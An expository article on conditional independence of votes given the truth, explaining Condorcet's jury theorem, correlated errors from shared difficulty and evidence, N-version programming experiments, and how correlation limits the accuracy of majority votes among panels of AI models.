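# Conditional independence of votes given the truth, and what its failure means for systems that combine several models

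## What does it mean for votes to be independent given the truth?

Votes on a question with a correct answer are conditionally independent given the truth if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing how some voters voted gives no further clue to how the others voted. The voters may be jurors, doctors, sensors or computer programs. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, relied on a closely related assumption in the jury theorem he published in 1785. According to the theorem, a large enough group of voters, each somewhat better than a coin toss, will almost certainly answer a yes/no question correctly by majority vote.

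Systems that put one question to several AI models often assume that the models' votes are independent given the truth. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that this assumption underlies majority voting, weighted majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each voter's error rates without an answer key.

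Suppose a company uses nine language models to check medical claims, such as the claim that two drugs interact. Each claim is an item, and the nine models are the panel. The correct answer to an item is its truth, written Y, which writers on juries also call the state of the world, or just the state. Model i's reply, "yes" or "no", is its vote, vᵢ. A model's competence is the probability that its vote matches the truth. Competence can differ between true and false claims. For example, a model may recognise 90% of the true ones and only 60% of the false ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the medical terms sensitivity for the rate on true claims and specificity for the rate on false ones.

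These probabilities are proportions within some set of items. "Right 90% of the time when the truth is yes" means that the model labels as true 90% of the true claims the company might submit. The same model may do better on drug labels than on case reports, and votes that are independent given the truth for one set of claims may not be for another.

### The factorisation

As an equation, the assumption says that for every truth y and every pattern of votes

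P(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ | Y = y) = P(v₁ | Y = y) × P(v₂ | Y = y) × … × P(vₙ | Y = y).

Votes are independent given the truth if, among true claims, the probability of any pattern of votes equals the product of the individual votes' probabilities, and the same holds among false claims, where the models may have quite different error rates. For example, if three models each recognise 80% of true claims and their votes are independent in this sense, they vote yes, yes, no on a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and all three miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Checking only pairs of votes is not enough, because three votes can be independent in every pair and still be dependent as a triple.

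One can test the equation by multiplying the judges' separate voting rates and comparing the product with the actual probability of a pattern of votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges, in which judges 1 and 3 resemble each other and judge 2 tends to vote the other way. When the true label is 1, the separate rates imply a probability of about 0.07 that judge 1 votes 0 while judges 2 and 3 vote 1. The actual probability is about 0.0002, because judges 2 and 3 both vote 1 on only about 0.03% of the items whose true label is 1.

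The factorisation makes the panel simpler to describe. Nine yes/no votes can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Their probabilities sum to one, so a full description takes 511 numbers for true claims and another 511 for false ones. If the factorisation holds, each case needs only nine numbers, which are the models' individual probabilities of voting yes.

With more than two answers the saving grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied nine language models that labelled 1,000 items with one of three labels: "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A full description would need 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 numbers for each true label, far more than 1,000 items can pin down. Kohli instead estimated a confusion matrix for each judge, a table that gives, for each true label, the share of the judge's votes going to each of the three. For the whole panel that comes to 18 free numbers per true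 label. Kohli then simulated how often the majority would be right if judges with those error patterns voted independently. (The matrices differ between bands of easier and harder items, so the simulated votes are independent given the label and the difficulty together, which is a weaker assumption than independence given the label alone.)

### More than two answers

On a yes/no question there is only one way to be wrong, so anyone who knows the truth can work out a vote from whether the voter was right, and vice versa. Writing the factorisation for votes is therefore equivalent to writing it for correctness, as Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in *Jury Theorems*. With three or more answers the two versions are no longer equivalent, because voters who are wrong can give the same wrong answer or different ones.

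Two judges might each choose "entailment" 80% of the time, "neutral" 15% and "contradiction" 5% on items whose true label is "entailment". Under the factorisation, both are wrong on 4% of these items. They both say "neutral" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% and both say "contradiction" on 0.25%, so they give the same wrong label in five-eighths of their joint errors. The judges could instead give the same wrong label whenever both are wrong, choosing "neutral" on 3% of the items and "contradiction" on 1%. Each judge could still choose each label as often as before, and both would still be right on 64% of the items, as they would be if their correctness were independent. But the factorisation would fail, because they would give the same wrong label on 4% of the items rather than 2.5%.

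Independent votes can therefore still coincide on wrong answers. Two judges that both tend to answer "neutral" wrongly will often make the same mistake by chance, at a rate equal to the product of their individual rates. Only an excess or shortfall relative to that rate counts against the assumption. An excess matters a good deal for a panel that decides by plurality, because wrong votes rarely outvote the right answer unless they concentrate on the same wrong one.

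Karge and Rudolph, in *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*, define the condition for any finite number of alternatives and for voters who may approve several at once. For each alternative, the probability of any pattern of approvals, given the actual state, is the product of the voters' separate probabilities. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) applies the same condition to voters' private opinions, before an opinion leader may have swayed them. The distinction between private opinions and final votes is useful for panels whose members see each other's answers, because their first answers may satisfy the condition when their final ones do not.

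### Independent votes, independent correctness and independence given the truth

Independence of the votes given the truth is easily confused with two other conditions: that the votes are independent unconditionally, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether another is. An example with two voters is enough to show that all three differ.

Suppose half of the claims are true and each of two voters is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike. Each voter then says "yes" to half of all claims, so if their votes were independent overall, both would say "yes" to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of claims. If the votes are instead independent given the truth, both say "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the true claims and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the false ones, which is 34% of all claims. The votes are then correlated, but only because both voters respond to the truth, so nobody should want to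 remove this correlation. Whether one voter is right is still independent of whether the other is, since both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims, true and false alike.

Now suppose each voter is right on 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and their votes are still independent given the truth. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so if correctness were independent, both would be right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the claims. But both are right on 81% of the true claims and 36% of the false ones, which averages 58.5%. If one voter was right, the claim is more likely to be true, and because both voters do better on true claims, the other is more likely to have been right too. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this argument against the assumption that correctness is unconditionally independent. In their examples, guilt may be easier to detect than innocence, or global warming easier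 to detect than its absence, and they call such asymmetry "the rule, not the exception".

One formula covers both cases. Let π be the share of claims that are true, and let a and b be the probabilities of some event (a "yes" vote, say, or a correct one) among true and among false claims. For two voters with the same a and b, if the factorisation holds,

P(the event for both) − P(the event for one)² = π(1 − π)(a − b)².

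For the votes of the 80% voters, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so the right side is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, the difference between 0.34 and 0.25. For the correctness of the voters at 90% and 60%, it is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, the difference between 0.585 and 0.5625. As long as the stock contains both true and false claims, the right side is zero only if a equals b. For votes, a equals b when voters say "yes" equally often whether or not the claim is true, which makes their votes useless. For correctness, a equals b when voters are equally accurate on true and false claims.

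Independent correctness does not guarantee the factorisation either. Two voters could each be right on 80% of claims in both states, yet both be right on 68% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. They would then err together on 8% of true claims and on no false claims, whereas independent votes would give 4% in each state. If true and false claims are equally common, both voters are right on 64% of all claims, so their correctness is independent overall even though their votes are not independent given the truth.

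| Two voters, half the claims true | Both say "yes": actual, and if votes were independent | Both right: actual, and if correctness were independent | Factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of true and 80% of false claims | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.64, 0.64 | holds |
| Right on 90% of true and 60% of false claims | 0.485, 0.4225 | 0.585, 0.5625 | holds |
| Right on 80% of each, with joint errors only on true claims | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.64, 0.64 | fails |

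The voters who err together only on true claims produce the same overall mix of votes as the ordinary pair at 80%. In each pair, both vote "yes" on 34% of claims, both vote "no" on 34%, and they split on the rest. A correlation between votes is not enough to show that the votes are dependent given the truth, and a check of overall correctness alone can miss such dependence. Detecting it requires examining the votes separately on true claims and on false claims.

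Votes can be dependent given the truth even if the voters never communicate. Misleading evidence or shared training data can push several votes the same way on the same item, and that influence remains once the truth is fixed.

### Condorcet's theorem, with and without the state

The original form of the theorem assumes independent correctness, meaning that whether each voter is right is independent of whether the others are. It also assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. For panels of odd size, the probability that the majority is right then rises as the panel grows, and approaches 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also titled *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's text does not follow the conventions of modern mathematics, and later authors supplied the formal statement.

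The state-conditional form replaces independent correctness with the factorisation, which requires votes to be independent given each state. Within each state, all voters must also be equally competent, with competence above one half. The level may differ between states, so the voters who are 90% competent in one state and 60% in the other qualify. The conclusions are the same as before.

We can prove that accuracy approaches 1 by treating each state separately. Among the true claims, every voter is right with probability p, so the expected share of right votes is p. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of voters n grows. This formula depends on the factorisation, which makes the covariance between each pair of voters zero. Without it, the variance would also include those covariances, and their contribution need not shrink. By the law of large numbers, the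 share of right votes approaches p as n grows. Since p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. The same reasoning applies to the false claims. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the two states, so it also approaches 1.

That accuracy rises at every step takes a separate argument. Start with n = 2m + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only when the old majority hung on a single vote. They rescue a wrong majority if exactly m of the old votes were right and both new ones are. They spoil a right majority if exactly m + 1 of the old votes were right and both new ones are wrong. With q = 1 − p, the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiling is

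C(n, m) × (pq)ᵐ⁺¹ × (p − q),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. This is positive whenever p is above one half. Going from one voter at 0.8 to three adds 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096 and so lifts accuracy to 0.896. The survey *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) treats the limit as an immediate consequence of the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in Condorcet's day, and locates his novelty in the other half of the theorem.

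For a finite panel, the number of right votes within a state follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. It gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.267 | 0.154 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
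| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.980 | >0.999 |

When votes are independent given the truth, a majority vote among nine voters who are each wrong three times in ten is wrong only about once in ten. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

One has to read the table separately for each state before averaging. For nine voters who are right on 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the majority is right on 99.9% of the true claims and 73.3% of the false ones, or 86.6% overall when half the claims are true. Averaging the voters' competence to 75% first and then applying the binomial formula would give 95.1%. This error comes from using Condorcet's original form where only the state-conditional form applies, even though the factorisation still holds.

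Even when votes are independent given the truth, a larger panel becomes reliably accurate only if its voters are right more than half the time on true claims and on false claims, not merely on average. Voters who recognise 95% of true claims but only 40% of false ones are right 67.5% of the time if half the claims are true. As a panel of such voters grows, the chance that its majority accepts a claim approaches 100% whether the claim is true or false, so its accuracy falls towards 50%. A model with a strong bias towards answering "yes" can therefore have a respectable average score and still be a poor choice for a large panel.

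Later versions, several of which Karge and Rudolph compare, keep the factorisation but relax the other conditions. In the version by Christian List and Robert Goodin (2001), voters choose among any finite number of answers and the most popular answer wins. Voters only have to choose the right answer more often than each wrong one, so a large panel still finds the truth if its members choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. Guillermo Owen, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld (1989) let competence vary from voter to voter and require only that the average exceed one half. Accuracy still approaches certainty as the panel grows, provided the average stays above one half by a fixed margin, but it may not rise steadily, because adding a weak voter can make a small panel of strong voters less accurate.

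When a system samples one fixed model many times on a single item, with the same prompt and settings, the votes meet the independence requirement almost by construction. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that the binomial formulas hold exactly for such samples if each one is an independent draw. But these votes are independent given the item, and the p in the formula is the model's chance of being right on that particular item. When p is below one half, the top row of the table applies, and more sampling makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

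### Sufficient, but not necessary

Together with competence, the factorisation is enough for Condorcet's conclusions, but it is not necessary. Sasahara and colleagues construct a case in which three advisers are all right with probability 0.5, exactly two are right with probability 0.3, and none is right with probability 0.2. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their correctness is strongly correlated, at about 0.52. The majority of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time. The majority of this panel is right 80% of the time, because there is never a case where only one adviser is right and the other two outvote it.

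Large panels can tolerate some dependence too. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by Philip Boland and colleagues in which voters first form independent judgements, each right with probability p, and then each copies an opinion leader with fixed probability r. If the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability (1 − r)p, and if that exceeds one half, a large panel outvotes the leader. The limit therefore still holds when r is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 29% for p = 0.7. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a suitably chosen voting rule still converges on the correct answer among correlated voters if the average covariance between them becomes small as their number grows.

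These results concern what happens in the limit, or in panels constructed as examples. The binomial values for a panel of a given size rely on the factorisation. Without it, three voters who are each right 70% of the time can have a majority that is right anywhere from 55% to 100% of the time, depending on how their errors overlap.

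## Why do votes stay correlated after the truth is fixed?

Votes stay correlated because things other than the truth of an item can influence several voters at once. Suppose the company's nine models all read the same retrieved document before they judge a claim about two drugs, and the document is misleading for one claim in ten. Each model errs 10% of the time when the document is sound and 80% of the time when it is misleading, and given the document, the models err independently. Each model is then wrong on 17% of claims. If one model is wrong, the chance that the document was misleading rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance that a second model is also wrong rises from 17% to 43%. If these error rates are the same for true and false claims, the models' errors remain correlated after the truth is fixed, even though the models have not communicated.

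Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012) bases its criticism of Condorcet's theorem on cases like the following. In late 2007, a government asks economists whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still look at the same bank balance sheets and interpret them with the same theories. The same weather may also give them headaches. Both the balance sheets and the headaches can make many economists wrong at once, although only the balance sheets are evidence about the recession.

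The argument relies on a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If events are correlated and none of them influences another, they have common causes, and holding all of those causes fixed removes the correlation. The factorisation conditions only on the truth, so any other common cause that varies among items with the same truth will normally break it. The exception is when the influences happen to cancel exactly, a possibility that the philosopher David Estlund raised and that Dietrich and Spiekermann consider exceedingly rare.

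Votes can also be dependent given the truth without any common cause, if the truth depends on separate facts that different voters check. In one of their examples, two parties form a coalition only if both are willing, and each of two experts studies one party. Suppose each party is willing half the time, independently of the other. Each expert knows whether the party they study is willing, and predicts a coalition exactly when it is. When no coalition forms, each expert has wrongly predicted a coalition a third of the time, but they never both make this mistake. If their votes were independent given the truth, both would make it one time in nine. A system that splits a claim into parts and gives each model one part to check has this structure.

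Shared training data are a slightly different kind of common cause, because they stay the same from one claim to the next. If several models learned from texts that repeat a mistake about some drug, they will all do poorly on claims that involve the mistake. The shared data affect the votes by making the same claims hard for all the models.

### Items that are hard for everyone

Let p(x) be the probability that a voter is right on item x. Suppose two voters have the same p(x) and vote independently given the item. On item x, both are right with probability p(x)². Averaged over items, the probability that both are right is E[p(X)²], whereas independent correctness would make it (E[p(X)])². The difference is the covariance of their correctness:

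Cov(voter 1 right, voter 2 right) = E[p(X)²] − (E[p(X)])² = Var(p(X)).

The same calculation works for true claims alone or for false claims alone. The factorisation therefore requires that a voter's competence be the same on practically all true claims, and the same on practically all false ones. A variance cannot be negative, so difficulty that affects two voters equally can only make their errors coincide more often than independent errors would. (The formula π(1 − π)(a − b)² for voters who do better on true claims than on false ones is this variance when competence depends on nothing but the truth.)

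Suppose voters are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the other 20%, with the same mix of easy and hard items among true and false claims. Each voter is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of items. Two voters both err on 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 10.6% of items, almost all of them hard. Independence given the truth would imply 0.22² = 4.8%, less than half that rate. The gap of 5.8 percentage points is the variance of competence across items, 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.0576.

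| Voters | Majority right on easy items | Majority right on hard items | Majority right on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 81.9% |
| 25 | >99.9% | 1.7% | 80.3% |

Condorcet's theorem applies separately to the easy and hard items. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable on the easy items and less reliable on the hard ones. A majority of five is already right on 99.1% of the easy items, so more voters can improve that figure only slightly. It is also right on 16.3% of the hard items, and that figure has further to fall as voters are added. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five voters and then falls towards 80%, the share of items on which a voter is right more often than not. If votes were independent given the truth, five voters with 78% competence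 would reach 92.6%.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had long made hardware more reliable by duplicating components, which wear out separately. But software fails because of design mistakes, and different programmers may make mistakes that cause failures on the same inputs.

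Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, measured the difficulty of an input x by the proportion θ(x) of programmers, in a large population, whose program would fail on it. The programs of two programmers picked independently at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the same result as for voters, with errors in place of correct answers. The programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for every input, and the variance of θ(x) measures the departure from independence.

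The same is true of highly reliable programs. Lacking data, Eckhardt and Lee invented a plausible distribution of difficulty, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority of five versions would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Under this distribution, reaching that level takes seventeen versions. Under another distribution, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added, as in the example of the voters.

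The result is an average over the choice of programmers. A finished program either fails on a given input or does not, and two particular programs may have no failures in common even if the population they come from tends to have trouble with the same inputs. Likewise, a given pair of AI models on a panel may do better or worse than the average for their population.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different development methods, where inputs that are hard for one method need not be hard for another. For two voters with different competences p₁(x) and p₂(x), the covariance of correctness becomes Cov(p₁(X), p₂(X)), which can be negative. For example, suppose each of two voters is again right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the rest, but no item is hard for both. They both err on 3.4% of items, fewer than the 4.8% expected from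 independent voters. Building voters differently reduces their shared errors in this way only if different items are hard for each.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail together. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification, which engineers had already debugged in an earlier study, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

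Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Three or more versions failed together in 704 tests, which probably would not have happened even once if failures were independent. One Virginia version and one Irvine version both failed on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected under independence. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

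About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some programmers who had to check whether three points lie on a straight line tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Nobody copied these mistakes, and according to Knight and Leveson, the specification did not cause them either. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, or that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper co-written by Littlewood, examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may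 also make the versions' remaining failures more alike.

The experiment is strong evidence against independence for this one program, and Knight and Leveson claim only that. The programs were short, and most of the programmers were students with less than a year's professional experience. A version also counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two versions that failed together did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, and a vote might still have exposed the disagreement. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. They concluded that using several versions may still help, but less than it would if failures were independent. The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. According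 to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification.

### Repeated samples of one model

Repeated samples from one model are independent given the prompt, so they fit the difficulty model almost exactly. They are not independent given only the truth, because the model is more likely to be right on some prompts than on others. If the first sample is wrong, the prompt is probably hard for the model, so a second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

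Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply the theory to teams of this kind in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Dividing the variance of p(x) by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the model's average competence, gives the ordinary correlation between the correctness of two samples. For the voters in the table, this correlation is 0.0576 / (0.78 × 0.22), or about 0.34. It can be high even though the samples don't influence each other, and it was high in the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested.

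With more than two possible answers, the plurality vote converges on the model's most common answer to the prompt as the number of samples grows. To compare the right answer with any one wrong answer, we can score each sample +1 for the right answer, −1 for that wrong answer and 0 for anything else. The scores are independent, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches the difference between the two answers' probabilities. The right answer therefore eventually wins if it is more probable than each wrong answer, as in List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem, and loses if some wrong answer is more probable. As the number of samples per prompt grows, accuracy over many prompts approaches the share of prompts on which the model's most common answer is right. Convergence can be slow when the two probabilities are close. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and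 its most common wrong answer 35% of the time, it takes roughly 800 samples for the right answer to have a 95% chance of getting more votes than that wrong answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the prediction with 13 open-weight models and up to 30 samples on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and science. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of a plurality vote. The predictions differed from the observed accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on average. Going from two samples to thirty raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

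These small gains may not carry over to other models. None of the 13 had more than about 20 billion parameters, and the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their accuracy rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of samples went from one to thirty. This is consistent with the theory, because reasoning can lead to many different wrong answers and leave the right one as the most common. Making the samples more varied is not enough by itself. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one model, which makes its choice of words more random, the correlation fell and the thirty samples more often included at least one right answer. But the plurality was right no more often than before, because the extra variety consisted of scattered wrong answers.

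### Independence or competence

If difficulty and misleading evidence make votes dependent, we can condition on them as well as on the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann do this by defining the problem facing a group as the truth together with all common causes of the votes, and assuming that votes are independent given the problem. This is much more plausible than independence given the truth alone, but it makes Condorcet's other premise, that each voter is right more than half the time, much less plausible. A voter may well meet that standard over all true claims, but there is no reason to expect it on every problem, including those with misleading evidence. In *Jury Theorems*, they give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors who are competent in general will usually get this case wrong.

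Dietrich had already argued in 2008, in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, that one cannot justify competence and independence at once. Conditioning on the truth alone makes competence plausible and independence implausible, and conditioning on the whole problem does the reverse. Combining competence given the truth with independence given the problem does not make large groups reliable. In an example from the 2012 paper, economists advising a government are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half, and their votes are independent given the problem. Each economist is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because its majority almost always gets the harder problems wrong.

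Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the requirement that competence exceed one half on every problem with a weaker one, which they later named "tendency to competence". It has two parts:

- All voters have the same competence on any given problem.
- For every ε > 0, competence of ½ + ε is at least as probable as competence of ½ − ε. (For continuous distributions, the comparison is between densities.)

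Under this axiom, a problem on which voters are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as one on which they are right 30% of the time, and likewise for every other such pair. If votes are also independent given the problem, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that the majority's accuracy never falls as the group grows, and that it approaches

P(competence > ½) + ½ P(competence = ½).

As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches a limit below 1, unless voters are more often right than wrong on practically every problem. Large groups are therefore better than small ones but can still be wrong.

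The voters in the table violate the axiom. Their competence is 0.3 on 20% of items, so the axiom requires competence 0.7 on at least 20% of items, but they have it on none. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that accuracy keeps rising, and accuracy falls after five voters. The formula for the limit still holds because it requires only independence given the problem, and it gives a limiting accuracy of 80%.

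Satisfying the axiom does not make a panel better. If the voters' competence on the easy items were 0.7 instead of 0.9, they would satisfy the axiom, and their majority's accuracy would rise from 62% with one voter to 67% with three and 74% with nine. But the original panel would still be more accurate at every size, because it is just as good on the hard items and better on the easy ones. The axiom is a condition for accuracy to grow as voters are added, and a panel can fail it by being so good on easy items that extra voters have nothing left to improve there. Dietrich and Spiekermann also note that distributions with only two levels of competence are somewhat artificial, and that the axiom is easier to satisfy when competence can take a full range of values on both sides of one half.

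Eckhardt and Lee used essentially the same condition in 1985, but stated it for failures. They assumed that inputs on which a given minority of programs fail, say 30%, are at least as common as inputs on which the corresponding majority, 70%, fail. They proved that several versions together then fail no more often, on average, than one. Dietrich and Spiekermann also proved that reliability never falls as the group grows.

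### Deliberation and copying

Discussion before a vote threatens independence given the truth because it exposes voters to the same arguments. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it need not threaten independence given the problem. An argument that several voters hear is a common cause of their votes, like a witness report, so it belongs in the description of the problem. Votes can again be independent conditional on everything the voters said to each other. Deliberation then matters only for competence, and is worthwhile if it makes hard problems easier.

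Their defence depends on a condition stated in an appendix: no vote may itself cause another vote. The condition allows one voter to persuade another with an argument, but not to copy another's vote. Suppose two models are each right with probability 0.7, and the second sees the first one's vote. Half the time it copies that vote, and otherwise it answers independently. It is still right 70% of the time, but the probability that both models are wrong rises from 9% to 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%. Adding more detail to the problem cannot remove this dependence, because the second model copies the result of the first one's random draw.

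Many systems let all models answer, show them each other's answers, and count only the votes in a later round. The first answers are then common causes of the final votes, which can be independent given the full transcript. But this independence does not make the final votes more informative. Suppose nine models that are each right with probability 0.7 vote independently on an item, and then all adopt the majority's answer. Given the transcript, their final votes are trivially independent, because each is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The unanimous final vote is right with probability 0.901, exactly the same as the first majority. Conditioning on the transcript satisfies the independence premise, but the competence premise now fails whenever the first majority was wrong, because each model's probability of being right is then 0.

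The theorem also assumes that the distribution of competence stays fixed as the group grows. When models read each other's answers, adding members changes what each one reads, and this may change how competent each one is. Fortuna and Bertalanič found some evidence of this. They let models revise their answers over two more rounds after seeing what their teammates had written, and the accuracy of teams of five on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. But one teammate helped as much as 29 did, and a single model with five times the usual text budget gained 12.4 points. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the chance to reason before answering again. The study had no condition in which models revised alone, so this remains unsettled.

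After revision, teams of 30 were less accurate than teams of five for six of the 13 models, more accurate for three, and not clearly different for the other four. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that models may adopt a wrong intermediate result when several teammates share it. The declines were largest on problems with many steps, which fits this explanation, but Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test it directly.

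## How much accuracy does a majority vote lose when votes are correlated?

A majority vote improves on a single voter because chance errors tend to cancel, and positive correlation limits how far they can. Take items with the same truth, and suppose that each of n voters is right on them with probability p and that the correctness of any two voters has correlation r. The share of right votes is still p on average. Its variance is the sum of n variances, each p(1 − p), and n(n − 1) covariances, each r × p(1 − p), all divided by n²:

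Var(share of right votes) = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation differs from pair to pair, r is the average over pairs. As the panel grows, the variance approaches r × p(1 − p), so it shrinks towards zero only when r is zero.

In the earlier example, voters are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the rest, so p is 0.78 and r is about 0.34. The standard deviation of their share of right votes is 26.5 percentage points with nine voters and 24.9 points with 25, and it never falls below 24 points. With independent voters and the same p, it would be 13.8 and 8.3 points. The variance of the share for n correlated votes equals the variance for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. This effective number of votes cannot exceed three in the example.

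The variance of the share of correct votes gives only a loose bound on how often the majority is wrong. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a wrong majority is at most the variance divided by (p − ½)². For a very large panel of these voters, the bound is 73%, but the actual error rate is 20%. A closer estimate requires the whole distribution of the share.

### One shared factor

A common way to get that distribution is the one-factor normal model, which Li and Hai (2026) apply to panels of AI models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. For a given truth, it generates the votes on an item as follows:

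1. Draw a number W from the standard normal distribution. All voters share it, and a high W means that something about the item misleads them.
2. Draw a separate standard normal number εᵢ for each voter.
3. Give voter i the score Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ. Each score is again standard normal, and any two scores have correlation ρ.
4. Count voter i as right if Zᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This happens with probability p.

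The latent correlation ρ is larger than the correlation r between the votes. At p = 0.8, ρ = 0.6 gives an r of about 0.37, and ρ = 0.2 gives an r of about 0.10. Using ρ instead of r in the variance formula therefore overstates the variance.

Once W is fixed at some value w, the voters are independent, and each is right with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w)/√(1 − ρ)).

An infinitely large majority is right if this probability exceeds one half, which it does when √ρ × w is below Φ⁻¹(p). The majority therefore errs on exactly those items where W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, and its error rate is

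error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Li and Hai call this the Vasicek limit, a name from the modelling of loans that default together. At p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the majority is wrong when W exceeds 1.09, which happens on 13.9% of items. Adding voters does not help on those items, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The model also gives error rates for finite panels. These are for voters who are each right 80% of the time:

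| Latent correlation | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters | No limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% | <0.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 13.9% |

At a latent correlation of 0.6, the available improvement is only about six percentage points, and nine voters get most of it. At 0.2, the error floor is much lower, but the error with 25 voters is still somewhat above it. Li and Hai found average latent correlations near 0.6 between open-weight language models from different families, but the pairs varied a great deal. Over the middle 90% of their estimates, a majority vote of infinitely many voters with accuracy p = 0.8 would still have between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error.

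Both p and ρ can differ between true and false claims, in which case one has to compute the floor for each and average the two. (The difference also matters for how many "yes" votes a panel should require when the two kinds of error have different costs.)

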